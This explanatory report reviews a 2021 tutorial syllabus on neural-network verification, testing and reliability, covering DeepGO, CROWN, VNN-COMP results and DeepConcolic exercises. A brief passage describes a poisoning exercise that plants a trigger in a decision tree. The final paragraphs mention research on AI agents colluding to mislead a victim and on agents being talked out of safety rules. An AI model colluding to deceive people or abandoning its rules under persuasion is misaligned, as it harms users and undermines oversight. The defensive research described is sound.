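Every value of x₁ that the outer search tries requires a complete search over the remaining inputs. If each level takes 10 samples, two inputs need 100 evaluations, eight need 100 million, and the 196 pixels of a 14 by 14 image need 10¹⁹⁶. An adaptive version saves time by working on the most promising subproblem first, but the number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The possible error grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

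The robustness check uses the function w, which is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the original label. If the maximum of w over all allowed changes is not above zero, no allowed change alters the decision. DeepGO can also calculate the full range of the network's confidence in a label. Because the network is continuous, each value in the true range has an input that produces it.

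Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska proved that the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that may change, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They considered this dependence on inputs an advantage over methods whose computation grows with the number of hidden neurons, because networks usually have far more neurons than inputs. The advantage holds if an attacker can change only a few inputs, but not if the attack changes every pixel of a photograph.

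### When DeepGO's guarantee holds

The proof requires K to be larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. One can calculate a safe K from the weights, layer by layer, but the result is often too high. For the tiny network, each of the two layers can stretch its input by a factor of √2, so this calculation gives K = 2 instead of 1. The limit on each half is then 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, which is only just enough to prove the property.

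A K that is too high makes the search slow, so Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska also proposed estimating it by multiplying the steepest slope found so far between neighbouring samples by a factor greater than 1. They argued that this does not compromise convergence, because the estimate exceeds the true constant once the samples are dense enough. But the search may stop before then, so DeepGO is sound only with a proven K. In the tiny network, the first two samples, at −1 and 1, both give y = 1. The steepest slope so far is 0, so the estimated K is 0, both bounds equal 1, and the search stops with a minimum of 1, although the true minimum is 0.

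Even with a valid K, DeepGO is complete only up to its tolerance. If the property were that y never exceeds 1, any K above 1 would leave the upper bound on y slightly too high to prove this, however many samples were taken.

### DeepGO's experiments

The speed comparison used networks with two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 10, and one output.

| Layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
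| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska reported an average 36-fold speedup over SHERLOCK. Most of this comes from the last two networks, since DeepGO was only 1.4 to 4.8 times as fast on the first four. They took the other programs' times from the SHERLOCK paper and trained their own networks on that paper's data, so the programs may not have run on identical networks. However, DeepGO ran on a laptop, while the other programs ran on a 23-core workstation. The table supports the claim that DeepGO scales well with the number of neurons, but the networks had only two inputs, which is close to the best case for DeepGO.

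The image experiments used seven networks of 5 to 19 layers, trained on handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The researchers chose 20 images and four groups of eight pixels, and let every pixel in one group take any value from black to white. For one image of a 0, this could lower the shallowest network's confidence from 99.95% to 74.36% at worst. No other label could then have more than 25.64%, so these changes could not alter the network's answer. For an image of a 9, the same kind of change could lower the deepest network's confidence to 1.8% and make it answer 8. Another network's confidence never fell below 94.2% on that image and pixel group.

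No network was safe in every test. These results are more informative than a yes or no because they include the worst input and how bad it is. But the eight pixels are only 4% of the image, and the guarantee does not cover the usual L∞ attack, which makes small changes to all the pixels at once.

A 2019 extension used the Hamming distance, another name for the L0 norm. It computes upper and lower bounds on the number of pixels an attacker must change, averaged over a set of test images, and tightens the bounds as it runs. A preprint with nearly the same title, *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), reports tests on 15 networks, five of them for ImageNet. The L0 norm suits the method because an attack may involve few pixels, but the number of pixel combinations still grows quickly. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels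 and about 80 million triples.

Later work focused on problems with few inputs. In the 2022 talk, Huang described GeoRobust, which searches for the worst geometric transformation of an image. Its inputs are the transformation's parameters, one for a rotation and two for a shift, however many pixels the image contains. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), from Exeter, extended Lipschitz-based verification to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

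### DLV and DeepGame

The syllabus also lists DLV and DeepGame under global optimisation, although both search a finite set of changes. DLV goes through the network layer by layer, using a constraint solver to search a small region at each one. Huang gave DLV its own heading in his talk, separate from global optimisation.

DeepGame turns the search into a game in which one player chooses a part of the image and the other changes pixels in it. If the players cooperate, the game finds the smallest change that fools the network. If they compete, it measures how well the first player can protect the image by choosing robust parts.

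Checking a finite set of points does not by itself rule out violations between them, but a Lipschitz constant K can bound the output there. On the tiny network, every x is within 0.5 of a point on the grid −1, 0 and 1. With K = 1, y can therefore exceed its largest value on the grid by at most 0.5, so it is at most 1.5, which proves the property. A grid this fine soon becomes too large to search as the number of input variables grows.

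| Methods | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| MILP, Reluplex | Yes, with exact arithmetic | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| AI2, MaxSens, DeepSymbol | Yes | No, unless combined with enough splitting |
| DeepGO | Only if K is at least the true Lipschitz constant | Up to the tolerance |
| DLV, DeepGame | Only if the set of changes is fine enough | For the finite set of changes |

### The presenters' own work in the syllabus

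Of the proposal's 47 references, 21 have at least one presenter as an author, including 13 of the 17 in the part on verification and validation. Six of the nine references for the verifiers themselves are the presenters' own, including all five for global optimisation.

The CIKM call that Lipani circulated asked presenters not to focus "exclusively" on their own results, and the proposal meets that condition. Some emphasis on the group's own methods is reasonable, since the group did some of the earliest work in the field. But Reluplex appeared at the same conference as DLV in 2017, and being early does not explain why one group's methods should make up a whole family in a survey for newcomers. A student could easily conclude that global optimisation was as widely used as the other two families.

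The emphasis would matter less if the syllabus had not left out two important methods, randomised smoothing and the CROWN line of bound propagation.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead of analysing it. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the true probability of that answer is at least p, where p is above one half, no change with an L2 norm below

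σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's decision. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the safe distance is about 0.64.

The method works for any architecture and needs no Lipschitz constant or access to the weights, so researchers could apply it to ImageNet classifiers by 2019. However, each image requires many runs of the network, and noise usually lowers accuracy. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, and it has a small chance of being wrong because p is estimated from samples. It would have been one of the most practical methods for an audience of data-mining engineers with large models to learn.

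### Bound propagation

CROWN, published in 2018, belongs to the approximation family. Instead of giving each neuron a fixed range, it encloses the neuron's output between two straight lines and carries these through the network. If v lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(v) is never above (v + 1)/2. For the tiny network this gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, so the property follows without any splitting.

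Later versions improved the lines and added splitting. α-CROWN uses gradients to adjust the slopes so that the final bound is as tight as possible. β-CROWN handles the extra constraints that come from fixing a neuron as on or off. Together they allow branch and bound, in which the verifier calculates a bound, stops if it proves the property, and otherwise splits the problem and tries again on each part. Graphics processors can work on many parts at once. Both extensions had appeared by spring 2021, in time for the CIKM proposal.

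### Which methods scaled

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives the best comparison of verification programs. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, thirteen programs took part. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best program on each set scored 100. The table shows selected results from the main track, which had 24 sets and 3,373 problems.

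| Program | Approach | Place | Score | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation with branch and bound | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Mixed, including bound propagation and MILP | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Abstract interpretation with splitting | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Constraint solving with approximation | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
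| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 12 | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |

Ladner and colleagues concluded that bound propagation with branch and bound performed best, as it had the year before. No entrant described a Lipschitz-based method like DeepGO. SobolBox came closest, but it has no valid bound between samples, so its proofs are unsound. Elena Botoeva, who had joined the presenters for the IJCAI tutorial, co-wrote the seventh-placed program, Bright, which also uses bound propagation. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

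α,β-CROWN uses MILP on smaller networks, and NeuralSAT combines a constraint solver's search with approximate bounds, so the competition does not show that constraint solving failed. The most successful programs use approximation to rule out most cases and splitting to settle the rest. NeuralSAT lost all its points on two sets of problems because 94 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

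Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. ACAS Xu is a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original verification took from seconds to days per problem, and some problems never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN has also proved all 18 properties of a much larger image network, which has 138 million parameters.

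Small networks can also be hard to verify. On two small vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties at a budget of just 1/255. A program called ACT certified all 200, but the problem set was a poor test of soundness because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. The organisers also penalised ACT for ten answers on other problem sets that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

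Provable robustness also remains far below the robustness measured by attacks. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the competition's designers had trained two networks for verification. The better one classified 57.19% of ordinary images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.49%. The best RobustBench model kept 75.28% accuracy under attack at the same budget.

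## Testing exercises, the textbook and later tutorials

Engineers can test networks that are too large to verify. The syllabus therefore followed verification with software testing, in which a program generates many inputs and checks the network's answer to each. The best guide to this part is *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a set of exercises that Ruan and Huang wrote with four co-authors. The tutorial proposal cites it.

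No slides or recordings of the tutorial itself have turned up, though Ruan and colleagues gave a website for each of the three other runs. They promised a "hands-on introduction" but didn't say whether attendees would work through these exercises. For the other subjects, the closest substitute for a course text is the 2020 survey that the three presenters wrote with five colleagues. It is a guide to the literature on verification, testing, attack and defence, and it adds interpretability.

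The exercises use four free programs, which cover convolutional networks, recurrent networks, random forests and universal attacks. The random forest program demonstrates data poisoning, which is not in the 2021 syllabus. Using 184 doctored examples and a training set of about 7,200, it makes a decision tree give a chosen answer whenever three sensor readings take particular values. The attack works every time in the test, and the tree loses little accuracy on ordinary data.

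The exercises require Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in 2023. Berthier and colleagues suggest running the programs in a sandbox, because unexpected use could, in the worst case, delete whole directories.

### Coverage criteria

In ordinary software, coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Standards for aircraft and car software call for a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Neither measure suits a neural network, because it does the same multiplications for every input, so a single image runs all the code. Researchers instead count events inside the network, and a coverage criterion specifies which events a test suite must produce.

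The simplest criterion is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. A ReLU neuron is active when its output is above zero. In the two-neuron network from the verification section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the input x = 1 activates the first neuron and x = −1 activates the second, so these two tests reach 100% coverage.

Sign-sign coverage adapts MC/DC. It requires two inputs between which one neuron in a layer switches on or off, the others in that layer don't switch, and a chosen neuron in the next layer switches too. Each pair of connected neurons is a separate requirement, so the list soon becomes very long.

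Feature coverage counts larger patterns. The program summarises each layer's outputs in a few numbers, using a method such as principal component analysis, and divides the range of each number into intervals. A test suite covers an interval if enough of its inputs produce values in it. In the exercise on images of clothing, three numbers per layer captured only 17% to 47% of the variation in the layer's outputs, so a suite could cover every interval and still miss most of that variation.

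### How DeepConcolic finds a new test

DeepConcolic, the program for convolutional networks, takes its name from concolic testing, a software method that alternates between concrete runs and symbolic reasoning. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, were the first to apply the method to neural networks. For neuron coverage it works as follows:

1. Run the network on every input in the test suite and record which neurons are on.
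2. Choose a neuron that no test has switched on, and find the input that comes closest to doing so.
3. Solve for a new input, near the old one, that switches on the chosen neuron while the neurons in earlier layers stay on or off as before.
4. Check that the new input is close enough to the old one to deserve the same label. If so, add it to the suite.
5. If the network labels the two inputs differently, save the new one as an adversarial example. Return to step 2.

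Fixing the earlier neurons in step 3 makes that part of the network linear, so a linear-programming solver can handle it. MILP and Reluplex may have to consider exponentially many combinations of on and off neurons. DeepConcolic considers one combination at a time, so a failed search proves nothing about the others. On the two-neuron network, a test suite that contains only x = 0.4 leaves the second neuron off. The solver would return an x just below 0, which switches that neuron on.

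This approach suits the L∞ norm because "no pixel changes by more than q" is a pair of linear inequalities for each pixel. The L0 norm cannot be written this way, so DeepConcolic uses a different search for it that changes as few pixels as possible.

### From one image to 92 tests

The first exercise uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The network has two convolutional layers and about 155,000 parameters. DeepConcolic starts from one randomly chosen image that the network labels correctly. This image activates 9,822 of the 26,916 neurons, or 36.5%.

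The student asks for neuron coverage under the L0 norm and allows 100 attempts. The first attempt changes one pixel and activates 126 more neurons. One pixel can activate so many because each pixel feeds 288 neurons in the first layer alone. On the 63rd attempt, another one-pixel change makes the network give a different label. The 100 attempts take less than a minute. They add 92 images to the suite, four of them adversarial, and bring coverage to 56.9%.

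The second exercise uses the solver and the L∞ norm, and counts only the first layer to save time. Ten attempts produce ten new images in just under 15 minutes. They switch on 75 more neurons, and none is adversarial.

The table compares these runs with later ones. The activity data come from smartphones that 30 people wore at the waist. Each record has 561 features, and the network classifies it as walking, sitting or one of four other activities. The two neuron coverage runs began with one input and the others with 100.

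| Data | Coverage criterion | Search | Attempts | Coverage before and after | New tests | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Neuron | L0 | 100 | 36.5% → 56.9% | 92 | 4 |
| Clothing | Neuron, first layer only | Solver, L∞ | 10 | 37.5% → 37.8% | 10 | 0 |
| Clothing | Sign-sign | Solver, L∞ | 10 | 0% → 0.003% | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | Feature | L0 | 10 | 86.7% → 95.6% | 4 | 1 |
| Clothing | Feature | Solver, L∞ | 10 | 86.7% → 86.7% | 5 | 0 |
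| Activity | Feature | L0 | 1,000 | 40.0% → 88.9% | 111 | 0 |
| Activity | Feature | Solver, L∞ | 100 | 40.0% → 40.0% | 74 | 0 |

DeepConcolic's default definition of "adversarial" is loose, allowing L∞ changes of up to 0.25, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Even so, the solver runs found no adversarial examples. The solver searches for inputs that activate a neuron, and these won't necessarily change the label, whereas FGSM and PGD try to increase the loss directly.

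### Does high coverage mean few errors?

A test suite can reach full coverage and still miss an obvious error. Suppose again that someone claims the two-neuron network's output never exceeds 0.5. Together, the tests x = 0.1 and x = −0.1 switch on both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. Both tests give an output of 0.1, so both pass. But the claim is false, because x = 1 gives an output of 1.

The exercises contain similar evidence. On the activity data, the L0 search raised feature coverage from 40% to 89% without finding an error. Berthier and colleagues also show 54 generated inputs that the same network got wrong, so the search's failure to find errors doesn't mean that the network was robust.

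The exercise on recurrent networks shows that a coverage measure can be of little use once it reaches 100%. Its program, TestRNN, generated 10,000 clothing images in less than ten minutes. Neuron coverage reached 100% within the first 1,000 images, 149 of which were adversarial. The next 9,000 included another 1,457 adversarial images, although the program counted only 51 unique adversarial examples in the whole run. Over those 9,000 images, boundary coverage, which tracks extreme values in the network's memory, rose from 10% to 71%, but the share of adversarial images rose only from 15% to 16%.

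One random record from the activity data gave 99.4% neuron coverage, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Berthier and colleagues traced the figure to the way the network combines each layer with its ReLU. As a result, the program received no negative values from most layers and counted nearly every neuron as on.

Defenders of coverage can answer that its criteria are meant to help testers find behaviour they have not yet tried, not to count errors. Sun and colleagues called coverage a "proxy metric" for confidence in a network's safety, and DeepConcolic detects errors with a separate check. On this view, a measure that reaches 100% too quickly should be replaced by a stricter one. For recurrent networks, TestRNN has a stricter measure that counts patterns in the network's memory over time. It was still at 79% when neuron coverage had reached 100%.

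That is a good reason to use coverage to guide the search, but not to treat a high score as a sign of safety. Even as a guide, coverage has to find errors that an attack needing less computation would miss. The exercises don't compare it with PGD given the same computing time, which would have been the most useful addition for a student.

### From test results to reliability

An error rate on generated tests is a poor measure of how often a system will fail in use, because the generator doesn't choose inputs in the proportions that users will. For the last step of the syllabus, which deals with this problem, Ruan and colleagues cited two papers by Xingyu Zhao, Huang and others. One is about a safety framework for critical systems, and the other is about operational profiles, which describe how often each kind of input occurs in use.

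In its simplest form, the calculation is

chance of an error = sum over i of pᵢ · uᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of inputs of kind i and uᵢ is the chance that the network gets such an input wrong. Here is a made-up example for a camera on a vehicle:

| Weather | Share of inputs | Chance of an error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Fog | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
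| Total | 100% | | 0.38% |

On a test suite with equal numbers of clear, rainy and foggy images, the network's error rate would be about 7%, far above its rate in use. If the vehicle moves to a place where fog makes up 10% of the images and clear weather 81%, the error rate in use rises to 2.2%, although the network has not changed.

This explains why Ruan and colleagues wanted to treat robustness and generalisation together. Robustness tests around a known image help to estimate uᵢ for similar inputs. Generalisation concerns new inputs that may not resemble any the testers have tried. A reliability estimate needs both, as well as a good profile.

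The main difficulty with images is estimating the profile. Weather can be divided into a few categories, but a finer division of all possible images has so many regions that most will contain no data. The frequency of rare kinds of input is also the hardest to measure, and these inputs matter most when the network gets them wrong. Huang's group later applied its reliability methods to underwater vehicles, according to Huang's University of Liverpool page.

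### The textbook

In 2023 Springer published *Machine Learning Safety*, a 321-page textbook by Huang, Gaojie Jin and Ruan. Jin, a doctoral student of Huang and Yi, had led the work on weight correlation. The book's 17 chapters fall into four parts: Safety Properties, Safety Threats, Safety Solutions and Extended Safety Solutions.

The publisher's description of the textbook, reprinted in a German book catalogue, lists the same three groups of methods as the tutorial: attacks, formal verification and adversarial training. The textbook covers more kinds of models and threats. A bookseller's contents list includes a chapter on simple machine-learning models, one on probabilistic graphical models and an appendix on mathematical foundations. The list has only six chapters, so it probably reflects an earlier plan, but it suggests that the authors meant to cover more background than a conference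 tutorial could. Huang's research slides, *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, cite the textbook on poisoning, backdoors, model theft and privacy attacks.

For a newcomer, the mathematical background may be the most valuable addition, given the tutorial's light prerequisites.

Subhankar Ray reviewed the textbook for *Computing Reviews* in March 2024. In the catalogue's extract, he calls the authors "top researchers in the field" and, after a cut, says the book "leaves a reader longing for more profound insights". This sounds like a complaint about depth, though the cut makes it hard to be sure. By Huang's count, the book had more than 64,000 accesses by October 2026, which shows wide interest but not how many people read it or taught from it.

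### Later teaching and research

Huang has taught a second-year course on advanced AI at Liverpool since 2018 and publishes its materials as *AI Safety Lecture Notes*. The official aims in the University of Liverpool's *COMP219* (2022) concern general AI and machine-learning algorithms and do not mention safety, so the notes seem to emphasize safety more than the course description does.

In an October 2022 talk, Huang divided the field into falsification, explanation, verification, enhancement and reliability. The 2021 syllabus covered all of these except explanation, which concerns why a network gave a particular answer. Attacks and testing fall under falsification, and defence falls under enhancement.

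In September 2025, Huang taught a mini-course at TU Wien on a narrower subject, "Techniques for Certifying Robustness in Modern Neural Networks". Huang's view of certification had changed by then or soon after. In an October 2026 update to the University of Liverpool page, Huang still calls exact verification the "gold standard" but says it does not scale to networks in commercial use. Huang calls statistical guarantees the "practical sweet spot". Huang's examples are randomised smoothing, which the 2021 syllabus omitted, and conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often, on average, the set will contain the correct one.

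That is a large change of emphasis from the 2021 syllabus, and it is consistent with the trouble even the best verifiers had with small vision transformers.

The 2021 syllabus covered language only briefly, mentioning attacks on systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Huang's group has since surveyed the safety of large language models and worked on guardrails that filter their inputs and outputs, as well as methods for removing hazardous knowledge from them. In 2026 the group won an award for a paper on AI agents that collude to mislead a victim using only true evidence.

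Huang's group is continuing the work on reliability with funding from the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads. The group is developing ways to estimate how often AI agents will fail when failures are rare, for example when a user tries to talk an agent out of its safety rules. Ordinary random testing is slow for such problems because, if an agent fails once in a million attempts, a tester would need about three million random trials to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure.
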